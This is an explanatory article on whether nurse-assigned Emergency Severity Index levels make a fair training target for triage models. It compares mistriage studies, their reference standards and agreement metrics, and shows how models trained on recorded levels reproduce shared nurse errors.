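# Is the Emergency Severity Index a fair target for triage AI? Copying nurses' acuity levels versus predicting deterioration

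## What does an Emergency Severity Index level say about a patient?

The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) is a five-level scale that nurses in most US emergency departments use to decide which patients should be seen first. Level 1 is the most urgent and level 5 the least. The nurse assigns the level at triage, shortly after the patient arrives and usually before a physician has examined the patient or any test result has come back. Researchers and companies now build machine-learning models to help with this decision. They train the models on past visits and must choose a label for each visit. The label can be the level the nurse entered, a level that experts worked out afterwards, or something that later happened to the patient, such as admission to intensive care. The choice is hard because triage is meant to rank patients by urgency, meaning how much each of them stands to lose by waiting,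 and no hospital record contains that information.

Emergency departments triage because they cannot treat everyone at once. Americans made more than 143 million emergency visits in 2018, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), the manual for the current version of the scale. Gilboy, Tanabe and colleagues (2020) explain in *Emergency Severity Index*, the manual for the previous version, that a patient rated as less urgent than they are may get worse in the waiting room, and a patient rated as more urgent may take the bed that someone sicker needs. Nurses with experience of both emergency care and triage assign the levels. Physicians trained in the scale may assign them too, but nobody should change a level once a physician has seen the patient, so the level describes only the patient's condition on arrival.

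Emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel devised the scale in 1998. Two university hospitals adopted it in 1999 and five more hospitals in 2000. Gilboy and colleagues report that, for one of several later revisions, researchers followed 571 level-2 patients at five hospitals and found that 20% had received an immediate life-saving intervention. The designers then widened level 1 to include such patients, which produced version 4. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality originally maintained the scale. The Emergency Nurses Association acquired it in 2019 and released version 5 in 2023.

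The association reports that 94% of US emergency departments used the scale as of 2019. That figure comes from *Are Emergency Departments in the United States Following Recommendations* (Worth, Davis and colleagues, 2019), which surveyed nurses recruited from around the country and did not count departments, so it is approximate. Even so, use has grown. *More patients are triaged using the Emergency Severity Index* (McHugh, Tanabe and colleagues, 2012) found the scale in 56.9% of about 3,000 responding hospitals in 2009. Worth and colleagues also found that most departments did not meet even the minimum recommendations for running it, so hospitals may differ in how they assign a level 3.

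### The four decisions

The nurse makes four decisions, labelled A to D, in a fixed order. Suppose three patients arrive together. A 31-year-old man has swelling lips after a wasp sting, is wheezing and is close to fainting. A 58-year-old woman has felt pressure in her chest since breakfast but is alert and breathing comfortably. A 20-year-old student has twisted an ankle at football and rates the pain as 8 out of 10.

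Decision A is whether the patient needs an immediate life-saving intervention. Assisted breathing, defibrillation, blood transfusion and emergency drugs such as epinephrine qualify. Diagnostic tests do not qualify, even urgent ones such as a brain scan for a suspected stroke. The man with the sting needs epinephrine now, so he is level 1 and his triage is complete.

At decision B, the nurse can assign level 2 if the situation is high-risk, if the patient is newly confused, lethargic or disoriented, or if the patient is in severe pain or distress. The Emergency Nurses Association defines a high-risk patient as one whose condition could easily deteriorate or whose symptoms suggest a condition that needs time-sensitive treatment. Its examples include signs of a stroke, a possible ectopic pregnancy, fever in someone on chemotherapy, active suicidal intent, and chest pain that might come from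 the heart, so the woman is level 2. The student's level is less clear. The nurse must consider level 2 for a pain score of 7 or more but does not have to assign it. The association's example of severe pain that can wait is an orthopedic injury with intact nerves and blood supply, for which ice, elevation and a painkiller are enough for now.

At decision C, the nurse predicts how many different resources the patient will need before a physician can decide on discharge, admission or transfer. A resource is a type of test or treatment, so three blood tests count as one, while a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two. Intravenous fluids, injected drugs and a specialist's consultation count as resources, but a physical examination, tablets, splints and crutches do not. The nurse assigns level 3 for two or more expected resources, level 4 for one and level 5 for none. The student needs an X-ray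 and probably a splint, but only the X-ray counts, so the student is level 4.

At decision D, the nurse considers the vital signs of patients provisionally at levels 3 to 5. For adults, the danger thresholds are a heart rate above 100 beats a minute, a breathing rate above 20 breaths a minute, and an oxygen saturation below 92%. For children, the heart and breathing limits vary with age. If a patient crosses a threshold, the nurse reconsiders the level but doesn't have to change it. The student's pulse falls from 104 to 88 after ten minutes with the foot up, and the student stays at level 4. In the association's worked cases, a 57-year-old with a cough, a breathing rate of 26 and an oxygen saturation of 90% moves up to level 2, while a 34-year-old with abdominal pain, a heart rate of 102 and otherwise normal readings stays at level 3.

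### Danger at the top, resources below

Levels 1 and 2 indicate danger, while levels 3 to 5 mainly indicate how much work the department expects to do, with decision D as a safeguard against danger that the nurse missed. Danger and expected work need not match, but Wuerz and Eitel combined them deliberately. They wanted nurses to pick out the patients who could not wait and steer everyone else to the right part of the department. Many hospitals send all level-4 and level-5 patients to a separate fast-track area, where staff need to know how many tests to expect.

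The resource count is a much weaker measure of urgency. Unlike the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester triage scales, the ESI does not define how soon a physician should see a patient at each level. Gilboy and colleagues describe a triage level as a proxy for "how long an individual patient can safely wait". The 2023 handbook instead refers to physiologic stability and risk of deterioration. Neither description fits the step from level 3 to level 4, which is a difference of one resource.

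Sicker patients tend to need more tests, and the studies that Gilboy and colleagues review found strong relationships between ESI levels and both hospitalization and death. But an individual patient's level is only loosely related to how sick they are. A young man with pain in the lower right of his abdomen, who may have appendicitis, is level 3 because he needs blood tests and a scan. A carpenter with a clean cut who needs an X-ray and stitches is also level 3, by the same count of resources. That count can vary with local practice. The Emergency Nurses Association holds that a patient should need the same general resources in any department, yet according to a note to its own examples, a healthy 19-year-old with a sore throat is level 4 where the staff routinely take a throat culture and level 5 where they do not.

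Nurses assign most emergency patients to level 3, the middle level. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in Northern California. Nurses had assigned 0.6% of the visits to level 1, about 18% to level 2, 61.4% to level 3, 19.7% to level 4 and 0.8% to level 5. ACEP Now (2023), the magazine of the American College of Emergency Physicians, puts level 3's share at 50 to 70% and says these patients face long waits and an uncertain course. A model that reproduced the nurses' levels perfectly would put about three in five patients in the same group and provide no way to rank them within it.

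### What the record can confirm afterwards

Some of the nurse's four decisions are predictions that can later be checked against the hospital record, such as whether the man with the sting would receive epinephrine or whether the student would need more than one type of resource. Sax and colleagues used this kind of check on levels in bulk. A team of five physicians and three nurses sorted critical events into four tiers. The first tier covers life-saving interventions within an hour of arrival, such as invasive ventilation, along with events such as death in the department. The second covers first-tier events after that hour and some further emergency treatments, such as concentrated glucose. The team then wrote rules for each ESI level.

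| Level the nurse gave | Not urgent enough if the patient had | Too urgent if the patient had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (no higher level exists) | fewer than two resources and no first- or second-tier event |
| 2 | a first-tier event | fewer than two resources |
| 3 | a first- or second-tier event | fewer than two resources |
| 4 | more than one resource, a hospital admission, or an event in any tier | no resources |
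| 5 | any resource, a hospital admission, or an event in any tier | (no lower level exists) |

The rows for levels 2 and 3 have the same test for excess urgency, which is based on resources. No rule addresses whether a level-2 patient was in fact high-risk. Suppose the woman with chest pressure has a normal electrocardiogram and normal blood tests and goes home that evening. She used two resources and had no critical event, so either level 2 or level 3 would count as correct under the rules. Yet level 2 calls for prompt placement and treatment, while level 3 may mean hours in the waiting room.

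Better rules would not remove the difficulty, because it comes from the meaning of "high-risk". If 10 in every 100 patients with her symptoms are having a heart attack, then all 100 carried the same risk at the triage desk, and level 2 was right for the 90 who went home. You cannot tell from one patient's outcome what the risk was. Outcomes can show whether level-2 patients as a group fare worse than level-3 patients, which is a useful check on the scale, but they cannot show whether a particular patient belonged in the group. Some grounds for level 2 also have little to do with physical decline. For example, nurses should give it to survivors of sexual assault and to a health worker with a needle-stick injury, because preventive treatment works only if it starts early. If that worker has a blood test and some tablets, that counts as one resource, so the rules above would mark the level as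 too urgent even though the nurse followed the handbook exactly.

In a blinded check of 200 records, the rules matched human reviewers 96% of the time, and the disagreements came from things that are hard to capture electronically, such as pain and psychosocial problems. The rules did worse on a narrower group. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, applied them to patients with one type of brain hemorrhage, a torn aorta or a major heart attack, and reviewed 50 of the records by hand. The reviewers accepted fewer than half of the rules' "too urgent" verdicts. Many of the patients with that verdict had correctly received level 1 but passed through the emergency department so quickly, for instance on the way to a cardiac catheterization laboratory, that no critical intervention took place there.

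The handbook also warns that some level-1 patients go home the same day, since anaphylaxis or low blood sugar can be deadly on arrival but resolved by evening. The man with the wasp sting may well go home that day too.

### Three labels for the same visit

A developer who wants to train a triage model therefore has three candidate labels, and they can disagree about a single patient.

The **recorded level** is the one the triage nurse entered at the time. It is plentiful and easy to obtain, and it comes from the only person who saw the patient at that moment. It also reflects circumstances other than the patient's condition. The Emergency Nurses Association reports that nurses in crowded departments have tended to fit the level to the available beds, and that colleagues sometimes press them to downgrade a patient. The Version 4 instructions arguably encouraged nurses to consider beds, since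 they included the question of whether the nurse would give the patient the last open bed. Version 5 dropped the question, so levels recorded before 2023 follow slightly different instructions from levels recorded today, and a model trained on the older levels learns the older instructions.

The **expert level** is the one reviewers assign when they apply the handbook to the triage record afterwards. They don't have to judge in a crowded department or in a hurry, but they rely on what the nurse wrote down and cannot see how pale the patient was.

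An **outcome label** records what happened to a patient after triage, such as hospital admission, intensive care, an emergency procedure or death. Studies use these labels as proxies for deterioration, a serious worsening after arrival, and vary considerably in which outcome they choose. The labels don't directly include anyone's judgment of the patient's acuity, though they often depend on a physician's decision, such as the decision to admit.

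Suppose the nurse had recorded level 3 for the woman with chest pressure because no bed was free. Reviewers following the handbook would assign level 2, and an outcome label based on intensive care would class her with the patients who did not deteriorate.

Each of these labels can be used as a training target, which a model is fitted to reproduce, or as a reference standard, which is used to grade the model or the nurse. The two can differ. For example, a developer might fit a model to recorded levels and grade it against expert levels to see whether it had learned the nurses' errors along with their skill. If recorded levels fill both roles, a perfect score shows only that the model assigns the same levels as the nurses.

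### Measures of error and agreement

Undertriage means assigning a less urgent level than the reference standard gives, and overtriage means assigning a more urgent one. If experts review 100 patients and the nurse's level matches theirs for 70, is less urgent for 12 and is more urgent for 18, undertriage is 12% and overtriage is 18%. These rates depend on which patients are counted. If the experts put 20 of the 100 at level 1 or 2, and the nurse put 8 of those 20 at level 3, 4 or 5, undertriage among the patients in danger is 40%. The rates depend just as much on the reference standard. The woman entered at level 3 was undertriaged according to the experts but correctly triaged under the rules of Sax and colleagues.

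When the reference standard is a yes-or-no outcome, researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. For example, if two patients who went to intensive care had scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three who did not had scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the model ranked five of the six possible pairs correctly and one wrongly (0.4 against 0.7), for an AUROC of 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving them all would not change the AUROC, and a high AUROC does not show that a stated risk of 20% is accurate. Ties count as half a correct pair. A scale that puts most patients at level 3 produces many ties, which alone gives a model with finely graded scores an advantage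 over it.

For comparing two sets of levels, the usual measure is weighted kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. In the quadratic version the penalty is the square of the difference in levels:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference observed) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

The chance figure comes from pairing every level one rater gave with every level the other gave, regardless of patient. Suppose experts rate ten patients and put two at level 2, six at level 3 and two at level 4. Two nurses each agree with the experts on eight of the ten. Nurse X swaps the levels of a level 2 patient and a level 3 patient, so the average squared difference is 0.2. The chance figure is 0.8, which gives a kappa of 0.75. Nurse Y swaps the levels of a level 2 patient and a level 4 patient, so the average squared difference is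 0.8, the same as chance, and kappa is 0.

Gilboy and colleagues cite weighted kappas of 0.69 to 0.87 for 386 triage decisions on real patients, which they regard as acceptable to high. These figures show that two raters apply the scale similarly, but not whether their ratings track urgency. Quadratic weighting also assumes that the levels are evenly spaced, whereas the Emergency Nurses Association cautions that ESI levels are ordered without fixed distances between them and should not be averaged. With these weights, rating a level-2 patient as level 3 incurs the same penalty as rating a level-4 patient as level 5. The first mistake could leave someone having a heart attack in the waiting room, while the second may only mean that the nurse miscounted an X-ray.

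## How often is the recorded level wrong, and by whose standard?

Five studies of how often nurses enter the wrong ESI level reported rates from 17% to 66%. Nurses' accuracy probably varies much less than that, because the studies defined the correct level differently. Some used an answer key to written test cases, some used a second level assigned by the treating physician, and some applied a set of rules to the care the patient later received.

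### Answer keys and second opinions

In a written test, nurses work from the same information that the answer key is based on. Mistry, Stewart De Ramirez and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy and Reliability of Emergency Department Triage Using the Emergency Severity Index*, tested 87 trained nurses in Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, using standard cases and an answer key from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The nurses matched the key on 59.2% of cases overall, and on 76.4% of medium-acuity, 54% of low-acuity and 44.1% of high-acuity cases. They did much worse on children than on adults (46.9% against 66.2%). Overall accuracy did not differ by country or experience. Smith (2018), in *ESI*, a short review of the study, reports that the test had 25 cases and that the nurses rated urgency too low 27.6% of the time and too high 13.2% of the time.

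These figures don't carry over directly to a working department. The overall match rate depends on the mix of cases, and most real patients are at level 3, where the nurses did best. With the same accuracy in each group and the mix of levels in the Kaiser Permanente adult data, the nurses would have matched the key about 66% of the time. A nurse reading a paragraph also can't see the patient, which is one of the main advantages of being at a triage desk.

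The 59% test result has supported two different recommendations. Mistry and colleagues concluded that departments need more reliable triage tools. One of the researchers, Scott Levin, owned a start-up that had developed such a tool. The Emergency Nurses Association, which owns the scale, cites the same result as a reason to train nurses better.

For administrative reasons, emergency physicians at a hospital in Porto Alegre, Brazil, entered a second ESI level for every patient at the end of the visit, when they knew which tests the patient had needed and what had happened. In *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, Hinson, Martinez and colleagues (2018) used this second level as the standard for 96,071 adult visits and found that the first level differed in 16,426 of them, or 17.1%. Their percentages for each group of levels work out to about 8.8% undertriage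 and 8.3% overtriage.

This is the lowest of the five figures, partly because the researchers merged the five levels into three groups (1 and 2, 3, and 4 and 5). They reasoned that patients at levels 1 and 2 go straight to a room and patients at levels 4 and 5 go to the fast track, so mistakes within those pairs matter less. A nurse who gave level 2 to a patient in cardiac arrest would therefore count as accurate. The physicians also probably knew the nurse's level, since it had guided the patient's care, and some may have repeated it.

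Hinson and colleagues checked the physicians' levels against outcomes. Patients whom the physician moved to a more urgent group were more likely to be admitted and to have a critical outcome, such as intensive care or death. But the physician already knew about the admission when entering the level. The association would appear even if physicians had moved patients up only because they had been admitted, so it is weak evidence that the physician's level was closer to the patient's urgency on arrival.

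The mismatches followed a pattern that makes clinical sense. Among patients whom nurses had put at level 3, the odds that the physician would choose level 1 or 2 were about 2.5 times as high if the heart rate was below 50 and about 2.2 times as high if oxygen saturation was below 90%. The ESI's danger thresholds cover a fast heart rate but not a slow one, so the mismatches over slow heart rates may reflect a gap in the scale as much as mistakes by nurses.

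### Rules applied to later care

The most widely quoted estimate, that about a third of levels are wrong, comes from the Kaiser Permanente study of adults. Sax and colleagues used an algorithm to grade 5,315,176 visits. It first placed the most critical event of each visit in one of four tiers. Besides the two tiers described earlier, a third covers later admissions to intensive care or the operating room, transfers to another hospital and certain critical procedures, and a fourth covers some less critical drugs and transfusions after the first hour. The algorithm then counted the types of resource the patient had used and compared both results with the level the nurse had entered. As the table in the previous section shows, the rules generally require at least two resources for levels 1 to 3, one for level 4 and none for level 5, and a critical event can make a level count as undertriage.

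By these rules, 32.2% of the levels were wrong, with 3.3% undertriage and 28.9% overtriage. A June 2024 correction, *Clarification of Version Index Used in Study*, did not affect these figures. It specifies that the hospitals used version 4 of the ESI and removes a diagram that the journal had no permission to print. The abstract published under the original title, *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments* (2023), gives the same rates. Kaiser Permanente's press summary, *Widely used triage method overestimates severity of a quarter of emergency department*, puts overtriage at "about 25%" without explaining the difference. The article also gives a figure of 24.3%, but that is the share of overtriage that the researchers considered meaningful.

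The researchers called overtriage meaningful if a patient at level 2 or 3 went home without using any resources, which happened in 373,958 visits, or 7% of the total. They called undertriage meaningful if a patient at level 3 or 4 had a first- or second-tier event, or if a patient at level 5 had an event in any tier or used two or more resources. That happened in 57,794 visits, or 1.1%. By these definitions, about 8% of levels were meaningfully wrong, a quarter of the headline figure.

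The results for the sickest patients are more worrying. Of the patients who had a first- or second-tier event, nurses had put only 65.9% at level 1 or 2. The rest included stroke patients at level 4 who needed clot-dissolving drugs, and patients at level 3 with septic shock who needed a ventilator. Unless their condition changed after triage, those levels were wrong by any standard. The study's rules count 60.9% of patients with a first-tier event as undertriaged, but most of those undertriaged were at level 2 and so still had a claim to prompt treatment. Nurses had put 14.1% of the first-tier patients, about 4,000 people, at levels 3 to 5.

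Some patients counted as undertriaged may have become sicker after the nurse assigned their level. In nearly 12,000 visits, a level-3 patient received concentrated glucose, a treatment for low blood sugar, and more than half of these patients were taking insulin or a sulfonylurea, which lower blood sugar. Some may have had normal blood sugar at triage that fell while they waited for hours without eating. The researchers used treatment times to allow for such changes, but they acknowledge that their measures cannot fully account for unexpected deterioration.

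### Tests that the rules did not count

The overtriage figure depends on an accurate count of resources, but Kaiser's records were incomplete. The researchers could not reliably find specialist consultations or simple procedures such as stitching a wound, so they left them out, although the ESI counts both. The carpenter from the previous section, who needed an X-ray and stitches, is level 3 according to the handbook. The Kaiser rules count only the X-ray, so they classify level 3 as overtriage.

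The error count also depends on the physician. Sax and colleagues cite evidence that emergency physicians differ twofold in how many resources they use and how often they admit patients. So a nurse could give two identical patients the same level and be counted right about one and wrong about the other because different physicians saw them. Overtriage rates varied 2.5-fold among the 21 hospitals, and undertriage rates varied 3-fold. Some of that variation presumably comes from the nurses and some from the physicians, and the rules cannot separate the two.

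The rules are lenient in other respects. A patient who has a blood test and an X-ray, but no critical event and no admission, counts as correctly triaged at level 1, 2 or 3. Even a nurse who sent a stable patient to a resuscitation room would be counted as correct. The true error rate could therefore be higher than one-third, because that figure omits many possible mistakes among the three most urgent levels.

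The researchers validated the rules against human reviewers, but these were the same eight clinicians who had written the rules. Their 96% agreement with the algorithm shows that it did what they intended, but not that other clinicians would have written the same rules.

### Why the rates for children are so high

The same group later studied children at the same hospitals. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2024), in *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients*, graded 1,016,816 visits and found that 34.1% of the levels were correct, with 58.5% overtriage and 7.4% undertriage. The rules were similar, but a level-3 child with a single second-tier event, for example, counted as undertriage only if the child had also used more than one additional type of resource, according to MDedge's *How Common Is Pediatric Emergency Mistriage*. The list of events also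 differed, and included a lumbar puncture, suicidality as the main complaint, and two doses of the asthma drug albuterol.

Nurses had put about half the children at level 3, which had the highest proportion of errors. A likely reason is that many of these children needed one type of test or treatment instead of two. The missing procedures made this worse. In an editorial that MDedge quotes, Warren Frankenberger and two colleagues wrote that the omission "may systematically bias the analysis toward overtriage". In *Are ESI Levels Accurate for Triage of Pediatric Patients* (2025), a critical review from the Skeptics' Guide to Emergency Medicine, the reviewers agree that nurses often mistriage children but doubt the reported rate. They point out that other clinicians might have defined the errors differently, and that a level-5 child entered at level 4 may have come to no harm.

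Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, found almost the same rates in a very different group, patients aged 5 to 17 who came in with mental or behavioral symptoms. They used records from 15 emergency departments in the Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network (PECARN). Of the 74,564 visits they could grade, 34.4% had an appropriate level, 57.1% were overtriaged and 8.5% were undertriaged.

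The resemblance to the Kaiser figures is a coincidence. In the PECARN data, nurses had put 83.5% of the children at level 2. Only about 12,000 were at the other levels that can count as too urgent, so at least 30,000 of the 42,589 cases of overtriage must have been at level 2. The rules for that level were also quite different from Kaiser's, and relied mainly on what staff recorded soon after arrival. Level 2 was appropriate if the child's first vital signs were in the danger range, the pain score was 7 or more, the child was less than fully alert, or the child needed emergency medication more than an hour after arrival.

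These criteria are sensible for most illnesses, and they are closer to what the nurse knew than a count of later tests is. But under the handbook, nurses should also give level 2 to a child who is a danger to themselves or others, and the records did not contain that information. A 15-year-old who calmly describes a plan for suicide and has a normal pulse belongs at level 2 but would count as overtriage here. Suicide or self-injury was the main diagnosis group in nearly 18,000 of the visits. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they may have misclassified some correct levels as overtriage, and given the number of these visits, the share could be large.

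### One patient under two standards

Suppose a woman seven weeks pregnant arrives with pain on one side of her lower abdomen and normal vital signs. She might have an ectopic pregnancy, which can rupture and bleed, so the handbook puts her at level 2. A physician does a bedside ultrasound, finds the pregnancy safely in the uterus, orders one set of blood tests and lets her go home.

She has used one resource by the Kaiser rules, which count an ultrasound scan only if it is not done at the bedside. Had the physician sent her to the radiology department for the same scan, she would have used two. The verdicts on the nurse's level are as follows:

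| Level the nurse gave | Where she had the scan | By the handbook | By the Kaiser rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bedside | correct | too urgent |
| 2 | Radiology department | correct | correct |
| 3 | Bedside | not urgent enough | too urgent |
| 3 | Radiology department | not urgent enough | correct |

The woman's condition on arrival is the same in every row. In the third row, the nurse's level is wrong by both standards, but too high by one and too low by the other. Under the Brazilian standard, a physician filling in the second level might enter 2, because the woman was in real danger when she arrived, or 4, because she turned out to need one resource.

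### What a one-third error rate means for the label

The five studies differ in both their patients and their standards, so the standard alone may not explain the differences in their results. But the balance between the two kinds of error varies sharply among them.

| Study | Reference standard | Correct | Undertriage | Overtriage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistry and colleagues | Answer key to written cases | 59.2% | 27.6% | 13.2% |
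| Hinson and colleagues | Physician's level after the visit, in three groups | 82.9% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| Sax and colleagues, adults | Rules based on later care | 67.8% | 3.3% | 28.9% |
| Kaiser study of children | Rules based on later care | 34.1% | 7.4% | 58.5% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Rules based on early signs and later care | 34.4% | 8.5% | 57.1% |

Nurses underrated patients' urgency twice as often as they overrated it when their levels were compared with the answer key. Overrating was almost nine times as common as underrating when the standard was the care that Kaiser's adult patients received. A developer who wanted to correct the nurses' bias would assign more urgent levels after reading the first study and less urgent ones after reading the third.

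Some of the overtriage is also deliberate. If leaving a sick patient in the waiting room is 20 times as bad as giving a well patient priority, a nurse who is unsure should choose the more urgent level whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. Most patients near that threshold will turn out to be fine. Dana Sax, who led the Kaiser studies, says in Kaiser Permanente's summary that it is "better to err on the side of overestimation", though she adds that overtriage slows care and can waste resources. The adult data fit this approach, since the published counts imply that only about one in nine patients at levels 1 and 2 had a first- or second-tier event.

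Caution of this kind explains only part of the 28.9%. Most people with a suspected heart attack have at least two types of test, so level 2 counts as correct for them under the rules even when their hearts are healthy. Caution counts as overtriage mainly when a physician can rule out the danger quickly, as with the pregnant woman. There were fewer patients at levels 1 and 2 than cases of overtriage, so at least 37% of the overtriage was at levels 3 and 4. Some nurses may have chosen level 3 over level 4 to be safe, but many probably expected a test that the physician did not order.

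The finding that a third of recorded levels are wrong mostly means that nurses are poor at predicting how many resources a patient will need. That matters more for a model that directs patients to the fast track than for one that decides who can safely wait. For the second task, the more relevant finding is that about a third of patients with a critical event were at levels 3 to 5. The Kaiser rules can't supply the correct levels, because they depend on treatments and test orders that did not exist when the nurse made the decision. A developer who used them to "correct" the recorded levels would be training the model on an outcome label.

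## What does a model learn from the levels nurses assigned?

The simplest way to build a triage model is to train it to predict the uncorrected levels that nurses recorded. The model then learns how nurses assign levels. It may triage better than the average nurse if nurses' mistakes are random, or worse if they mostly go in the same direction. The recorded levels alone don't show which is true.

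### What the training rewards

Suppose a hospital's records contain many patients whose triage entries list the same complaint and similar ages and vital signs. Nurses will not have given them all the same level. Let p₁ to p₅ be the shares of these patients that nurses put at levels 1 to 5, and q₁ to q₅ the probabilities the model gives to each level.

Classifiers usually learn by minimizing a quantity called cross-entropy. For each visit, the training procedure looks up the probability that the model gave to the level the nurse entered, and charges a penalty of minus the natural logarithm of that probability. The penalty is 0 if the probability was 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Over the whole group,

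average penalty = −(p₁ ln q₁ + p₂ ln q₂ + … + p₅ ln q₅)

Compare this with the penalty for a model whose probabilities equal the nurses' shares exactly. Any other model pays more, by

extra penalty = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + … + p₅ ln(p₅/q₅)

Since ln x is never greater than x − 1, each term is at least p − q. The p's and the q's each add up to 1, so these differences add up to 0 and the extra penalty cannot be negative. It is zero only when q equals p at every level. Training therefore pushes the model towards the probability that a nurse would assign each level, given what is in the record, without using the correct level in the calculation.

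A real model only approximates these probabilities. Few records are exactly alike, so the model has to pool similar ones, and it may pool them badly.

### Errors that cancel and errors that stay

Suppose 100 patients with near-identical records should all be at level 2, but nurses put 42 of them at level 2 and 58 at level 3. A model that has learned the nurses' shares gives level 2 a probability of 42% and level 3 a probability of 58%, and its average penalty is 0.68. A model that gave level 2 a probability of 90%, which is closer to the truth, would have about twice the penalty (1.38). If the trained model then outputs the most likely level, it puts all 100 patients at level 3, including the 42 the nurses placed correctly.

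If nurses instead put 58 of the patients at level 2 and 42 at level 3, the model puts all 100 at level 2. That is correct for every patient, even though the nurses it learned from were wrong about 42 of them.

Whether a model reproduces nurses' errors depends on whether those errors are random or shared. Random errors depend on who was at the desk and how the shift was going, and another nurse would probably have chosen correctly. The correct level is then still the most common one, so a model that outputs the likeliest level discards the mistakes. Shared errors are those most nurses would make with the same patient. A model trained on them gives the wrong level to every such patient, including those whom some nurses rated correctly. More data does not help, because nurses would give 5,800 of 10,000 such patients the wrong level and 4,200 the correct one, and the model would only become more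 confident in the wrong level.

A developer can reduce the problem by using the model's probabilities directly. If the model assigned level 2 whenever it gave that level a probability above 30%, all 100 patients in the first example would get the right level. But the same rule would also assign level 2 to any group of true level-3 patients whom 35% of nurses overrate. The developer can't determine the right threshold from the recorded levels, because they only show how often nurses choose level 2, which was 42% in the first example even though all of those patients belonged there.

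It is hard to tell how much of nurses' error is shared. In the written test by Mistry and colleagues, nurses got more than half of the high-acuity cases wrong, so most nurses are probably wrong about some kinds of urgent patient. An overall error rate is less informative, because it doesn't show how the errors are distributed. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on levels from a children's hospital, and reports that overtriage at level 3 routinely exceeds 25% there. The model will mostly avoid this error if nurses overrate a quarter of the children with every complaint, but will copy it if they overrate nearly all the children with a few complaints. Having two nurses rate the same patients would not settle the question either, because nurses who share an error agree with each other.

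### What the nurse saw and the record leaves out

A model can also perform worse than the nurses it learns from when the nurses make no mistakes. For example, 100 patients with abdominal pain and normal vital signs might have identical records because nobody wrote down how they looked. Thirty of them are grey and sweating, and the nurses correctly put those 30 at level 2 and the other 70 at level 3. The model gives all 100 a 30% probability of level 2, so it outputs level 3 for everyone and misses the 30 sicker patients. The data would look the same if the nurses had disagreed about similar patients.

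*ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) measured how much a fuller record helps. It used MIMIC-IV-ED, a public database of emergency visits to a Boston hospital, to simulate 4,041 triage interviews in which one language model asked questions and another answered as the patient. After each answer, a simple statistical classifier predicted the level the nurse had recorded. Its accuracy reached 59% after ten rounds, compared with 42% for always guessing the most common level. Its uncertainty fell from 1.61 to 1.04 nats, a unit based on the same logarithms as the training penalty. This is roughly like going from five equally likely levels to just under three. The patients' answers clearly contained part of what had guided the nurses. The remaining uncertainty could come from unrecorded information, nurses' inconsistency or the classifier's simplicity.

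Crowding raises a different problem because it may affect the nurse's rating but has nothing to do with the patient. Suppose nurses assign level 2 to 70% of similar patients on quiet shifts and 30% on crowded ones, and half of all shifts are crowded. A model without information on crowding learns a 50% probability of level 2. A model that receives the arrival time may learn that these patients are less urgent on Monday evenings, when they will wait longest and a low rating is most dangerous.

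It is unclear how often nurses fit the level to the available beds in this way, and some research on crowding does not address the level itself. *Evaluating the effect of emergency department crowding on triage destination* (O'Connor, Gatien and colleagues, 2014) examined whether crowding affected where in the department 500 patients with chest pain or shortness of breath were sent. All 500 already had a high-acuity rating, so the study could not show whether crowding had lowered anyone's level.

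### Why a correct model can score badly

The same errors cause trouble when researchers use recorded levels as the reference standard. A model that is right about a patient loses a point whenever the nurse was wrong. Here are the 100 level-2 patients again, with one model that outputs the nurses' likeliest level and another that always gives the correct level:

| Nurses' levels | Model | Agreement with nurses | Actually correct |
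|---|---|---|---|
| 42 at level 2, 58 at level 3 | Nurses' likeliest level | 58% | 0% |
| 42 at level 2, 58 at level 3 | Correct level | 42% | 100% |
| 58 at level 2, 42 at level 3 | Nurses' likeliest level | 58% | 100% |
| 58 at level 2, 42 at level 3 | Correct level | 58% | 100% |

No model can score above 58% on these patients, because their records don't show which of them got which level. Across a whole hospital, the highest possible score is the share of patients who received the most common level for their kind of record. A model that always assigned the correct level would match the nurses only when they were correct, and its score could be lower than this maximum but never higher. When the most common level for a kind of record is wrong, a model has to assign that wrong level to reach the maximum.

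### A language model trained on nurses' levels

The study by Aljohani and colleagues gives an idea of where the ceiling may lie in practice. They started with Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model small enough to run on a hospital's own computers, and trained it further on 117,247 visits to the children's hospital. The model condensed each triage record into a short description, then learned to predict the nurse's level from that description. They tested it on another 353 visits with unusually complete records. They left out children with mainly psychiatric problems and those who had bypassed normal triage, so the test was probably easier than everyday triage.

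The extra training reduced the share of visits on which the model's level differed from the nurses' from 51.70% to 25.85%, with the remaining differences split almost evenly between undertriage and overtriage. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, without this training, differed on 56.98% of visits, mostly because it rated children as more urgent than the nurses had. As a result, it had the advantage of less often undertriaging children whom nurses had put at level 2. It gave these children level 3 or a less urgent level in 2.28% of all visits, compared with 6.25% for the trained model.

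Several older and simpler methods came close to the trained model. After similar training, the levels assigned by BERT, a language model from 2018, differed from the nurses' on 29.26% of visits, or about 12 more patients out of 353 than the trained model. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and uses no language model, differed on 32.95%. The nurses' labels may be limiting all of these methods, since such different methods performed so similarly.

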